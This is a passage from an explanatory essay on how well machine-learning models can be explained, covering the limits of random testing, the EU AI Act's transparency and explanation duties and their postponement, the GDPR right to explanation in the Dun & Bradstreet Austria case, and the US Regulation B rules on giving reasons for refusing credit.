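Testing on random cases still gives a useful guarantee, however expressive the model is. If a model makes no errors on a million cases drawn at random from a bank's customers, its error rate among such customers is very probably below three in a million. The guarantee no longer holds if the bank opens in another country or its customers change. Training tends to produce simple functions, which gives some reason to hope that the model will still work on the new cases, but a simple function can also rely on the wrong feature, as the pneumonia detector did with the word "portable".

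### What European law requires

The requirements of the EU's AI Act are narrower than Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, which says that the Act and other rules "now mandate explainability for automated decision-making systems". Most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

| Rule | What it demands | Position in December 2026 |
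|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Information for the organisation using the system, including its accuracy | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Effective human oversight | Postponed to the same dates |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of one decision | Applies formally, but without practical effect |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An explanation of one automated decision | In force |

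The European Commission's *Article 13*, as amended in July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, any known circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. The instructions must cover the system's technical means of explaining its outputs only "where applicable". A hospital could therefore lawfully use an unreadable model that came with adequate guidance and evidence of performance.

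The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who supervise the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Clinicians followed a biased model despite seeing explanations, which suggests that this will be hard in practice.

According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person significantly harmed by a decision has the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. A list of importance scores would not make that possible if the scores were unfaithful.

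The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, including credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review). They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. For those products, the Commission may also limit Articles 13 and 14 where other EU law gives equal protection.

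Article 86 of the Act was not postponed, but it depends on rules that were. According to a Commission presentation on the original proposal, included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until then, Article 86 therefore covers no systems. The final regulation postponed the same rules, so this reasoning still holds.

Many models may remain exempt from the Act's high-risk rules even after 2027. The rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The wording of this exemption seems to cover Article 86 as well, so a bank that bought a scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly changed its design might never have to give applicants an explanation under the Act.

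### The €10 phone contract

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives applicants a right to an explanation of fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The little information the customer received indicated very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

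According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, the company responsible must describe to the customer the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. A description of every step isn't enough either, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). So a bank couldn't meet the duty just by publishing its model's weights, even if the model were linear.

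The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This is close to the fewest-changes query, and a court could check the answer by running the model, which it couldn't do with an importance score. The words "actually applied" are also a problem for LIME, because a linear model that imitates a network near one applicant isn't the procedure the lender used.

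A company can't withhold information simply by claiming that it is a trade secret. It has to give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. This could help when a model can't be read because it is secret, but a judge will be no better able than the applicant to interpret ten million weights.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

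Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The reasons must be factors the lender actually used, and official guidance says that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant.

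In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, said in a circular that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that methods like LIME only approximate a model. Lenders must be able to confirm that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The Bureau can withdraw a circular, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act, which only Congress can repeal. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed removing liability for unintentional discriminatory effects from Regulation B. That would weaken one reason for lenders to audit their models by group, but it would not change the duty to give reasons.

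For scoring systems, the official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing an applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified. In the example, applicants score exactly 5 if they have only a and b, only a and c, or only b, c and d. If these three groups are equally common, they average 2 points for a and ⅓ of a point for d. The refused applicant has no points for either, so the lender would give the lack of a as the main reason and the lack of d as a minor one. That answer would comply with the commentary, but if d were much easier to obtain than a, it would be more useful to tell the applicant that adding d alone would have been enough.
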